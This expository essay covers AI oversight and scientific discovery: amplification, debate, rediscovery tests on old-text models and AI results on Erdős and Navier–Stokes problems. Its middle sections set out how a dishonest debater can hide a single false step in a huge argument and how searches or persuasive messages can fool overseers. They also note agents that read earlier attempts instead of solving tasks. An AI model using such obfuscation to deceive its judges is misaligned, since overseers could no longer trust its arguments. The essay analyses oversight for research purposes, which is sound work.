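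for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about what the two believe. E is the observer's expectation and E_A is the overseer's. Whatever the observer learns about their disagreement, her best estimate of X is what she expects the overseer's estimate to be.

An observer who trusts the overseer this much does not expect the computation to trick the overseer. However, the definition depends on the observer, and one who knows chemistry will not defer to an overseer who doesn't. Christiano considered the definition preliminary, and believed that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH satisfies it.

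### What it costs to understand an opaque computation

HCH could dominate a theorem prover by working out how and why it succeeds and then reasoning in the same way. Christiano's working assumption was that if the prover takes N steps, HCH should need only kN, where k is a fixed number. He applied a similar standard to amplification as a whole. In 2018 he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and in the discussion beneath the offer, *Prize for probable problems*, he said that he wanted the overhead of safety to shrink towards zero as a proportion of the total. The approach would count as doomed if the overhead grew faster than the resources needed by the unsafe system.

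A commenter on Zhu's question saw no reason why understanding a computation should take so few steps. Someone might have to disentangle a convoluted algorithm and then develop new theory to explain why it works. For a prover like Ramanujan, this might mean a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. If the number of steps needed grew with the square of N, understanding a computation of a billion steps would take 10¹⁸ steps. With k = 100, only 10¹¹ would be available, ten million times too few.

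The same commenter pointed out a difficulty that would arise even with a large enough budget. Training changes a model through many small adjustments, so an overseer that understood everything the model was doing would in effect be writing a program that way, and could probably write it faster by ordinary means. Rival developers who didn't insist on understanding their models would not have this disadvantage.

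Another commenter suggested a weaker version, in which the overseer rejects as problematic any computation it can't understand within kN steps. This is safer, but the rejected computation may be the one with the insight. Suppose computations the overseer can follow produce the right idea once in a billion attempts, and those it can't follow produce it once in a million. A million attempts of the second kind have a 63% chance of producing the idea at least once. If the overseer rejects those and makes a million attempts of the first kind instead, the chance falls to 0.1%.

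The overseer could instead keep the idea, ignore where it came from and judge it on its merits. Physicists did this with general relativity. Droste and Schwarzschild could calculate what Einstein's theories predicted without knowing how he had come to them. This policy is more dangerous for a drug or a computer program than for a theory, because a false theory usually does little harm before an observation exposes it. An overseer that ignores the process also can't meet Christiano's standard, which requires it to have all the information against a design that was available to the process that produced it.

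### Arguments with no findable flaw

Judging an idea on its merits means examining the argument for it, and honest workers can fail at this even when each does her own part well. The evidence comes from debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 and that is closely related to amplification. Two AI models argue for different answers and attack each other's weakest points until they reach a question a human judge can settle. For example, a model that has written a large program and a model that criticises it might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up without reading the program.

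In theory, the judge has very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures her work by the number of transcript bits she must inspect, and finds that very few are enough even for complex questions. The debaters have the harder job. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that the early results assumed an AI that could solve every problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that would take any known method an astronomically long time.

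*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what went wrong when people with ordinary abilities debated physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem.

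A false claim about a small number shows how it works. Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were not, it would have a prime factor below 93, and there are 24 primes to consider. She divides them into four groups of six and makes four claims:

1. None of the primes from 2 to 13 divides 8,633.
2. None of the primes from 17 to 37 does.
3. None of the primes from 41 to 61 does.
4. None of the primes from 67 to 89 does.

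Together these would prove her case. The first three are true, so a judge who checks one claim at random finds nothing wrong three times out of four. Her opponent can find the false one in a few minutes, because 89 is a factor.

But the opponent can't do this for RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. Both debaters know that one of the claims is false, but neither can tell which, however finely they divide the range.

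Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that failing to find a factor of such a number means very little. The physics arguments had no such giveaway. They also gave a general recipe for obfuscation. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, is as likely to be true as false. Then assert both A and "if A, then F". If A is true the second assertion is false, and if A is false the first is. Two more such statements, B and C, split each assertion again:

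| Step in the argument | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A", then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four steps is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. After 20 rounds of splitting there are about a million steps, and still only one is false. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

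The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are often long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, each had around 30 parts before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single part. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

Amplification has the same problem. A worker may split a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably, and nobody can tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without examining the whole tree.

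Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate and amplification can check arguments too large for one person, but perhaps only when the argument is small enough to search thoroughly or robust enough to survive a few errors. They noted that experts are often rightly 90% confident of things they could not prove to a layperson step by step. For example, an expert who has solved hundreds of similar problems may feel that one approach will turn out messy. Ramanujan's confidence in his formulas is an extreme case. An honest expert who relies on this kind of intuition could lose a debate to a dishonest one with a tidier argument.

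### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only assigns each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it judges to be wrong and labels that probability too high or too low. The models repeat these steps until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns a reward only when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error.

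A dishonest prover who knows that her argument has a flaw can't exploit it without knowing where it is. Suppose she makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01.

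Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator in this game can hold down a dishonest prover's average reward, even if her argument is obfuscated, by using somewhat more computing than she does. They also proved that an honest prover can win if she can answer every smaller claim herself and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, for some modest number ρ.

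For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find it works. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 20% of the time, even if the errors cluster in the worst possible way. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could, in the worst case, make it certain that the proof is wrong.

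The result therefore restores protection against obfuscated arguments, but under the estimator, honest arguments also lose if they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could send mathematical steps to a proof checker and use the new rules for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. This division would suit a theory of gravity fairly well, because a computer can check a long calculation, such as Einstein and Besso's for Mercury, while the debaters weigh the evidence.

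The bound on the estimator's computing grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims in each split, so ten claims multiply it by about a billion. The last step relies on a person with sound judgment. The guarantee covers rewards averaged over many questions, but someone assessing a proposed leap has only one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem, which came from a wrong definition of stability. Barnes thought the new rules did not solve the examples she had started from, because the honest arguments in those examples are themselves unstable.

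The most serious limit for the search argument is that the honest prover must already know whether her smaller claims are true. The rules are meant to bring out knowledge a model already has. A model that produces the right theory once in a million attempts has no particular reason to favor that attempt over the others, and its copies can't tell which one to defend. Debate could then help only with claims that a model can settle after the theory has been proposed, such as what the theory predicts for Mercury.

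*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge, and controlled for the possibility that the judges already knew the answers. Debate led people to correct their initial judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI models. Ten discoveries are a small sample, but the result raises a concern for amplification, because a person judges only at the top and copies of a model do all the judging below.

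### What a search does to its judges

An overseer that fails to recognise a good idea loses only that idea, but one that accepts a bad idea may do harm. Replacing insight with search makes this more likely, because a machine that tries every possibility lacks two safeguards that people seldom notice in human creativity. In the discussion beneath Christiano's prize, one participant observed that habits people can't describe steer them towards sensible ideas, and that nobody lives long enough to consider very many.

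Suppose that one proposal in a billion is harmful but passes every check. A person who has 10,000 ideas in her life has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever coming up with such a proposal, while a search through three billion proposals has a 95% chance of including at least one. More attempts don't improve the odds that an accepted proposal is right, and keeping the highest scorer lowers them. AI systems have already found ways to score well in tests without doing what the testers wanted.

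Christiano largely agreed about where the difficulty lies. He argued that if an AI system can learn to be creative by trial and error, an amplified system can too, because it can run the same search inside the amplification step. He thought the hard part was doing this without also creating a process that works towards harmful ends.

One of his defences was to limit how much each worker reads. If a worker can receive only short messages, researchers can test her on a large share of what she might see. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of the prize for arguing that this protects individual workers but not the system they form. Hackers sometimes take over a program by running fragments of its existing code in an order its author never intended. A hostile proposal might similarly lead a tree of workers, each doing a reasonable task, to a result none of them would have approved. William Saunders added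 that workers who see less may find it harder to notice an attack.

Christiano's other defence was to make the evaluator larger. He granted that someone who selects from a great many computations may find one that tricks the overseer, so the overseer should dominate the whole search, including the selection, and not just the winning proposal. Suppose a search generates a million proposals, each taking 1,000 steps, for a billion steps in all. With k = 10, the evaluator has ten billion steps. If quick checks remove all but one proposal, the evaluator can use nearly all of its steps on that one, about ten million times as many as it took to produce.

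This reply is strong when more work would reveal the flaw, as with a program that fails on rare inputs. It is much weaker against an obfuscated argument, where the work needed to find the flaw can grow far faster than the work needed to hide it. It also doesn't help with a mistake that every copy of the judge makes, and it relies on the kN assumption, now applied to a much larger computation.

### Messages that spread because they persuade

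A larger evaluator also has more workers who can mislead one another. John Wentworth, who argued from his experience of companies against splitting up intellectual work, described how this could happen in HCH. A worker far down the tree ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, the worker above passes it on, whether or not it is true. In an enormous tree this happens many times. Workers at each level pass on only some of the messages, so the ones that reach the top are those most likely to be passed on, even if every worker is honest.

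A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. If each worker asks ten others and there are six levels below the top, the tree has about 1.1 million workers. If one in 10,000 sends such a message, about 110 messages are sent. Suppose workers pass on a sober message half the time and a gripping one 90% of the time. After six levels, 1.6% of the sober messages survive, compared with 53% of the gripping ones.

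These pass rates are invented, and a designer could lower them by giving workers strict rules about what an answer may contain. But Christiano acknowledged that limiting what workers read also removes any knowledge they can use only when they see a lot at once, so the tree may no longer contain all the knowledge that the search has. Strict rules would also stop a message that contained an unfamiliar theory. In 1907, most physicists would have thought that a worker who reported that gravity and acceleration are the same thing had strayed from her question.

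Wentworth was much more hopeful about a group that could run experiments. Its members could test a message instead of relying on how convincing it sounded to the people who passed it on.

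## Rediscovery tests on models that have never read the answer

A judge can accept a leap only after some proposer has produced it, and nobody knows how often a language model would produce one. Asking a current model to derive general relativity from the physics of 1907 can't settle this, because the model has read many accounts of the theory and a right answer may come from memory. For the same reason, the exercise wouldn't test Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make Einstein's jump.

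According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a model to pretend that it is in the past doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. A model told to pretend that it is 1907 could avoid the word "relativity" and still know that falling bodies are worth thinking about, which few physicists thought then.

### Hiding the subject of the problem

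Researchers can also try to disguise the problem so that the model doesn't recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of this on an openly available model with 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each question gave the model two rival accounts of an episode in science, and the model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was dark energy and grey dust as explanations for why distant exploding stars look faint. Another was Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of the mass of fast-moving bodies.

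With the real names in place, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the episode whatever the symbols are called. Replacing names is therefore least useful for discoveries with famous mathematics.

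Lost memory probably doesn't explain all of the fall to 48%. Two of the five episodes were made up for the test, and on those the model scored 83% with names and 25% without. Names convey meaning as well as prompting recall, so removing them also removes information that a model would use to reason out the answer.

An early abstract for *AInstein* by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues describes recasting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. The experiments in the full paper (Mishra et al., 2025) use more ordinary material, 1,214 papers from a machine-learning conference. A language model turns each paper's abstract into a problem statement that leaves out the solution. A solver then proposes a method, revises it in response to criticism, and submits it to a second model, which accepts it or sends it back.

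A judge rated the best solver's proposals as feasible and likely to work on more than 70% of the problems, but they matched the published solution on at most 19%. Mishra and colleagues take this gap as a sign of reasoning rather than recall. That is plausible, but nobody built any of the proposals to check that they work. Switching judges raised the best solver's success rate from 74% to 84%, while its rediscovery rate barely changed. The model that wrote the problem statements also had access to the solutions, and some of the papers may have been public before the solvers finished training.

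The individual cases are more informative about leaps. One paper extended a kind of associative memory to a curved geometry that suits hierarchical data, and two models independently found the same idea. Another sped up AI agents by borrowing a technique from computer processors, which start work before it is clear whether the result will be needed. The models did not find this idea and suggested routine improvements, such as storing earlier results. They did well when the solution came from within a familiar area, but badly when it had to be borrowed from a different one, as Darwin borrowed from Malthus.

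### Hassabis's test

Keeping the answer out of the training text is a more thorough method. Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in New Delhi in February 2026 as a test of human-level AI. Developers would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis thought finding the right question would be much harder than answering it, and that "today's systems clearly would not be capable of doing that". He named the test again later that year. By then, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), he had shortened his forecast for human-level AI from 5–10 years to 2–3.

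Einstein had published the equivalence principle by the end of 1911, so a model trained on text up to then could already have read the best candidate for a leap and would only have to find the rest of general relativity. To test whether a model could find the equivalence principle itself, the training text would have to stop before Einstein's 1907 article, which introduced it.

A fuller protocol, called the Einstein Test, could use any past breakthrough:

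1. The developers give a testing team the system's architecture and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a breakthrough that the system has not seen and collects everything known before it. The system may train on this collection and consult it later, and the team checks that nothing else gets in.
3. The testing team tells the system which problems the scientists of the time could not solve.
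4. The system may ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the results if scientists of the time had them or could have obtained them. If not, the system may suggest another approach, which the experts then have to carry out.
5. The system runs until it claims success, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The third step is meant to avoid hints, but its example for special relativity contains one. The example is to ask the system to explain time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks), which nobody had observed in 1905. That question would have given a physicist of the time most of the answer.

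Under the fifth step, Einstein would have failed in 1913, when he published the wrong equations. The rule stops examiners from saying "try again" until the right answer turns up, but it limits the system to one official attempt, plus any searching it does privately. A failure would not show whether the system never had the idea or had it and rejected it. The protocol also doesn't specify how much time and computing the system gets, which largely determines how many private attempts it can make.

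Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it cannot have read about. This would let researchers use the strongest models, but a modern equivalent of special relativity is unlikely to appear between the end of a model's training and the test.

### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained language models only on old documents. The table includes their scores on the harder part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Most of the questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

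| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Science questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 24% |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion | – |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 28% |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, by version | 4 billion | 80 billion | – |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 36% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The scores, and the figures for Ranke-4B, come from *A Language Model from 1913* by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM.

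Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, comes closest to an actual attempt at rediscovery. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* as a recent try at Hassabis's test, though its models' training data ends before 1911. In *GPT-1905*, Hla (writing as mhla) says that the later model's training data covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon.

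Hla trained the physics version of GPT-1900 in four stages. The model learned from general text, then physics texts, then examples of how to respond to physics prompts. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for reasoning about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain certain observations. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay.

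The card lists a score of 0.58 for this version on a physics test but doesn't explain the scale. Hla kept the version from training step 385 because it scored highest. Picking the best of many versions on the same test tends to overstate ability, since some do well by luck. The task is also built on the assumption that the old physics fails, and it supplies observations chosen because they break it, so the model doesn't have to do the part that Hassabis considers hardest. These observations also gave physicists far more guidance than Einstein had for general relativity.

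Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because its training text runs fifteen years past general relativity. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) raise his question in *Introducing talkie* and suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Igor Sikorsky's 1935 patent for a helicopter. They tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to program from a few examples, giving each model 100 attempts at each problem. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, and their only correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, when given a function that shifts every letter five places forward, talkie wrote the inverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

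A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B. Its earliest version and TypewriterLM, whose training data ends in 1913, come closest to Hassabis's date. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test as a possible use for models of this kind, but their own tests cover language, grade-school science and historical events.

### Why a failure would show little

Before its physics training, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the science questions, so we should not expect it to find a new theory of gravity. Its low score is partly due to the tests, which use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in an older style, GPT-1900's score on them rose from 32% to 36%. But Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 52% of the science questions right, well ahead of talkie, which has more than three times as many parameters.

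Old text is also scarce and badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the raw output of scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, asked the chat version of talkie to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual test. Talkie replied that someone had made such a picture in 1860, inspired by pelicans that fish on horseback along the Rhine.

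Language is another obstacle. TypewriterLM, talkie and Hla's models learned almost entirely from English. Einstein's 1907 and 1911 articles were in German, and the review of the mathematics of curvature that Grossmann found was in French. A model that was not trained on this mathematics lacks something Einstein needed, and more attempts would not supply it.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a large improvement but still far behind the models of 2026. A cutoff before 1907 would also leave less text to train on. A failure would therefore mostly reflect the model's weakness and would be little evidence about what stronger models could do. Similarly, the Pythia models' failures at competitive programming gave no indication that Gemma-2B would solve some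 of the problems.

### What a success would have to exclude

A model could also succeed because later text got into its training data. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents for anachronisms, but talkie still produces information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This can happen when old books have new introductions or library records have wrong dates.

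Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that began before 1913. Library records may date every volume of a series by the year the series began, so later volumes can be mistaken for earlier ones. Physics journals are also series, and a single volume from 1916 could contain the whole theory of general relativity.

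Tests reveal few of these leaks, partly because the models can reproduce so little of their training text. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about events before and after its cutoff, it correctly dated and described 6.2% of the earlier events and about 0.1% of the later ones. If it reproduces leaked events at the same rate as earlier events, its training text may cover 1% to 2% of later events. This estimate is very rough because the 0.1% was a single event.

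Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. GPT-1900's conversational version learned from answers written by modern models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's replies during training, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists, like a website, after this process. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by building every example answer from the words of a single old document, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

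Hindsight is harder to remove from the grading. Suppose a model writes 1,000 vague paragraphs about gravity, and a grader who knows general relativity picks the one that sounds most like the theory. That choice adds about ten bits of information that the model didn't have. Someone reading the same paragraphs in 1907 might have preferred one about a hidden planet near the sun. The grader may also read a precise idea into a loose sentence. "Falling feels like floating" could pass for the equivalence principle, though it makes no claim about light or clocks.

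### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can test strong models on invented physics instead of hiding known physics from them. Shalyt and colleagues propose giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems find simple theories there but produce nothing comparable in real physics, the theories still undiscovered in real physics may be too complex, or too hard to test, for anyone to find. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) starts from Hassabis's proposal and separately tests four parts of a physicist's work: finding a regularity, stating it so that others can apply it, predicting from it, and reviewing the result.

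*Unsatz* (2026) reports results for nine models on 80 invented worlds. In each world, an agent pays for experiments and then writes a program that models the world's laws and has to pass hidden tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven each solved 17 to 24.

Most failed runs had enough data. In 268 of 490, the true program passed the hidden tests once its constants were fitted to the experiments the agent had bought. Better data alone seldom rescued a failed program. When the researchers refitted other agents' failed programs to Astra's experiments, in worlds Astra had solved, only 11 of 197 passed. Those agents had the wrong form of law. They also chose between revisions by how well each fitted the data they already had, a standard that would have favoured Hall's adjusted exponent for Mercury.

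This is better evidence about current models than the results from the old-text models, because no model could have read the answers and every model took the same tests. But people invented the worlds' laws, presumably from ideas that physicists and programmers already know, so solving a world doesn't require a concept that nobody has had.

### Counting the attempts

None of this yet gives a value for p, the chance that one attempt produces a leap. Researchers could estimate p by counting an old-text model's attempts and successes. For example, they could give a model trained only on text up to 1906 a list of the open problems of the time, including dead ends, and have it write 10,000 independent answers. Before the test, they would write down what counts as a success, which might be stating the equivalence principle for both light and falling bodies and correctly deriving a consequence from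 it.

If five of 10,000 answers qualify, p is about one in 2,000, and about 6,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one qualifying answer. If none qualifies, p is probably below three in 10,000 for that model and that prompt. The report should also include the best answer, so that readers can judge whether it deserves its grade. It can't replace the count, because a single excellent answer suggests a p of about one in ten if it came from ten attempts, but about one in ten million if it came from ten million.

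At these rates, a grader who wrongly accepts one vague answer in a thousand would count twice as many false successes as real ones. Researchers could measure how often the grader makes this mistake by mixing in answers to unrelated prompts without saying which they are.

A grader who knows general relativity can fairly measure coverage, as long as the standard is fixed in advance. The search argument also needs a judge who doesn't know the answer. The researchers should therefore use further copies of the model, or checks that a physicist of 1906 could have run, to choose one of the same 10,000 answers, and report how often the choice is one of the five. A random choice would succeed once in 2,000 times. If the judge does no better, the model could produce the idea but couldn't make use of it.

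Existing studies do parts of this, but none combines a counted sample, a standard fixed in advance and a historical leap. Levine and colleagues counted 100 attempts per problem and reported coverage, but they tested only short programs. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, kept its hidden simulator and scoring fixed while agents investigated invented worlds. In one of its two tests, it ran each model three times in every world and reported the best run. In the other, it made 50 attempts with each model and setup to see how much the results varied. Hla's card lists the settings for generating answers but not the number of answers per question. AInstein's solver revises a proposal instead of drawing a fixed number of independent ones.

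The number of attempts can overstate how many were independent. In ARIA's early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of working out the rules for themselves.

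## What AI systems had discovered by late 2026

Attempts are easiest to count in mathematics, where a proof checker can grade every answer and no model can have read the solution to an open problem. AI companies seldom include such a count in their announcements. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes and not failures, and often leave out what the attempts cost, how much experts helped, and how much of the solution was already published. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an extreme case of the last omission. In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found published solutions that the keeper of the list of Erdős problems had missed.

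### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that supplies the missing counts. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős problems, started with the 652 that were open in August 2026. He chose those he thought hardest and most interesting, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it, which came to 68 statements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave each of five models one attempt at every statement, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access or human help. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

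GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the setup, and the total rose to five.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
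| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 | – |

Longer attempts may explain the rise from two solved problems to five better than more attempts do, since every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300. Problem 1 did not need a second attempt. Astra solved it for $405 in the original run, where Epoch's meter had used a cheaper model's prices and so allowed nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score after correcting the prices.

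Repetition probably helped with problems 548 and 571. If Astra's true success rate on such a problem is one in three, there is a 70% chance that at least one of three attempts will solve it.

The 172 failures don't show that the other problems are beyond Astra. If Astra solves a problem one time in three, it will still fail three attempts in a row 30% of the time, so a few such problems may be among those left unsolved. Even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 45%. Success rates of one in a thousand matter more to the search argument, but a test of this size couldn't detect them, and a thousand attempts at one problem would cost $300,000 at the original budget.

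The extra solutions also cost much more. The original run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Further attempts brought the total to over $220,000, or roughly $67,000 per additional solution. We would expect this if early attempts solve the easy problems and the remaining problems have a much smaller p.

A better proposer achieved more than the extra attempts did. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by a newer OpenAI model. Astra had solved five across all of Epoch's attempts.

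Repeated solutions to the same problem did not always use the same argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments and the four solutions to problem 126 also used three, while the two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same.

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two work, but other sets can have a smaller maximum. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets people had found, it was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a maximum below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof builds these sets from a sequence of matrices. Bloom found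 it more natural to restate the proof in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

Astra also proved Erdős wrong on problem 74, where he and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists. These results count against Wolf's description of language models as yes-men, although the test accepted a disproof as readily as a proof, which encouraged disagreement.

It is harder to say how new the ideas are. Bloom had previously criticised using his list to measure AI progress, because many of the problems AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three earlier AI solutions to famous problems, which he calls a watershed. He and Adamczewski expect most solutions to the 68 to contain important new ideas. But they warn that a small adjustment everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem,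 and that experts need time to tell the difference.

They also point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that coming up with the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. In Astra's case, Erdős and Bloom had already come up with the statement.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

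The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians have wanted to know since the 1930s whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth in these equations, or whether the flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. The official problem statement has four versions, two of which ask for a proof of breakdown and allow an outside force to act on the fluid. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth force can cause such a breakdown in a fluid that starts at rest.

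OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its researchers found the proof. On 1 September they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, telling some groups to look for proofs and others for disproofs. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the related question. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest.

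A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the start. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

The agents built on one another's work, and people decided which problem looked most promising and when to share ideas between groups, so the result can't be treated as 10,000 independent attempts or used to estimate p. It does show that a huge group of agents can work on one hard problem without the confusion that Wentworth expected of large organisations. OpenAI reported no comparison with fewer agents working for longer, so it is unclear whether dividing the work was the best use of the budget.

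The rumour may have served as a hint, much as AlphaEvolve did better once its users told it that a better answer existed. OpenAI's researchers believed that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved Navier–Stokes. The pair had in fact solved a version of the viscosity-free problem that includes an outside force. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof also used a force. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind this approach and says that he knew of almost nobody else working on it. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. Its agents had received all four versions of the problem, so they could have tried the forced one without a tip.

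On either account, the agents followed earlier work by people. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could break down. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo presented a breakdown in the viscosity-free version of the equations, for a fluid in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Clay had stated the question exactly, and experts had begun to expect the answer that the agents found.

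OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof, which Astra took 17 hours to write and check. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs. So a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true is reading an argument that Lean has not checked. Clay had said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried".

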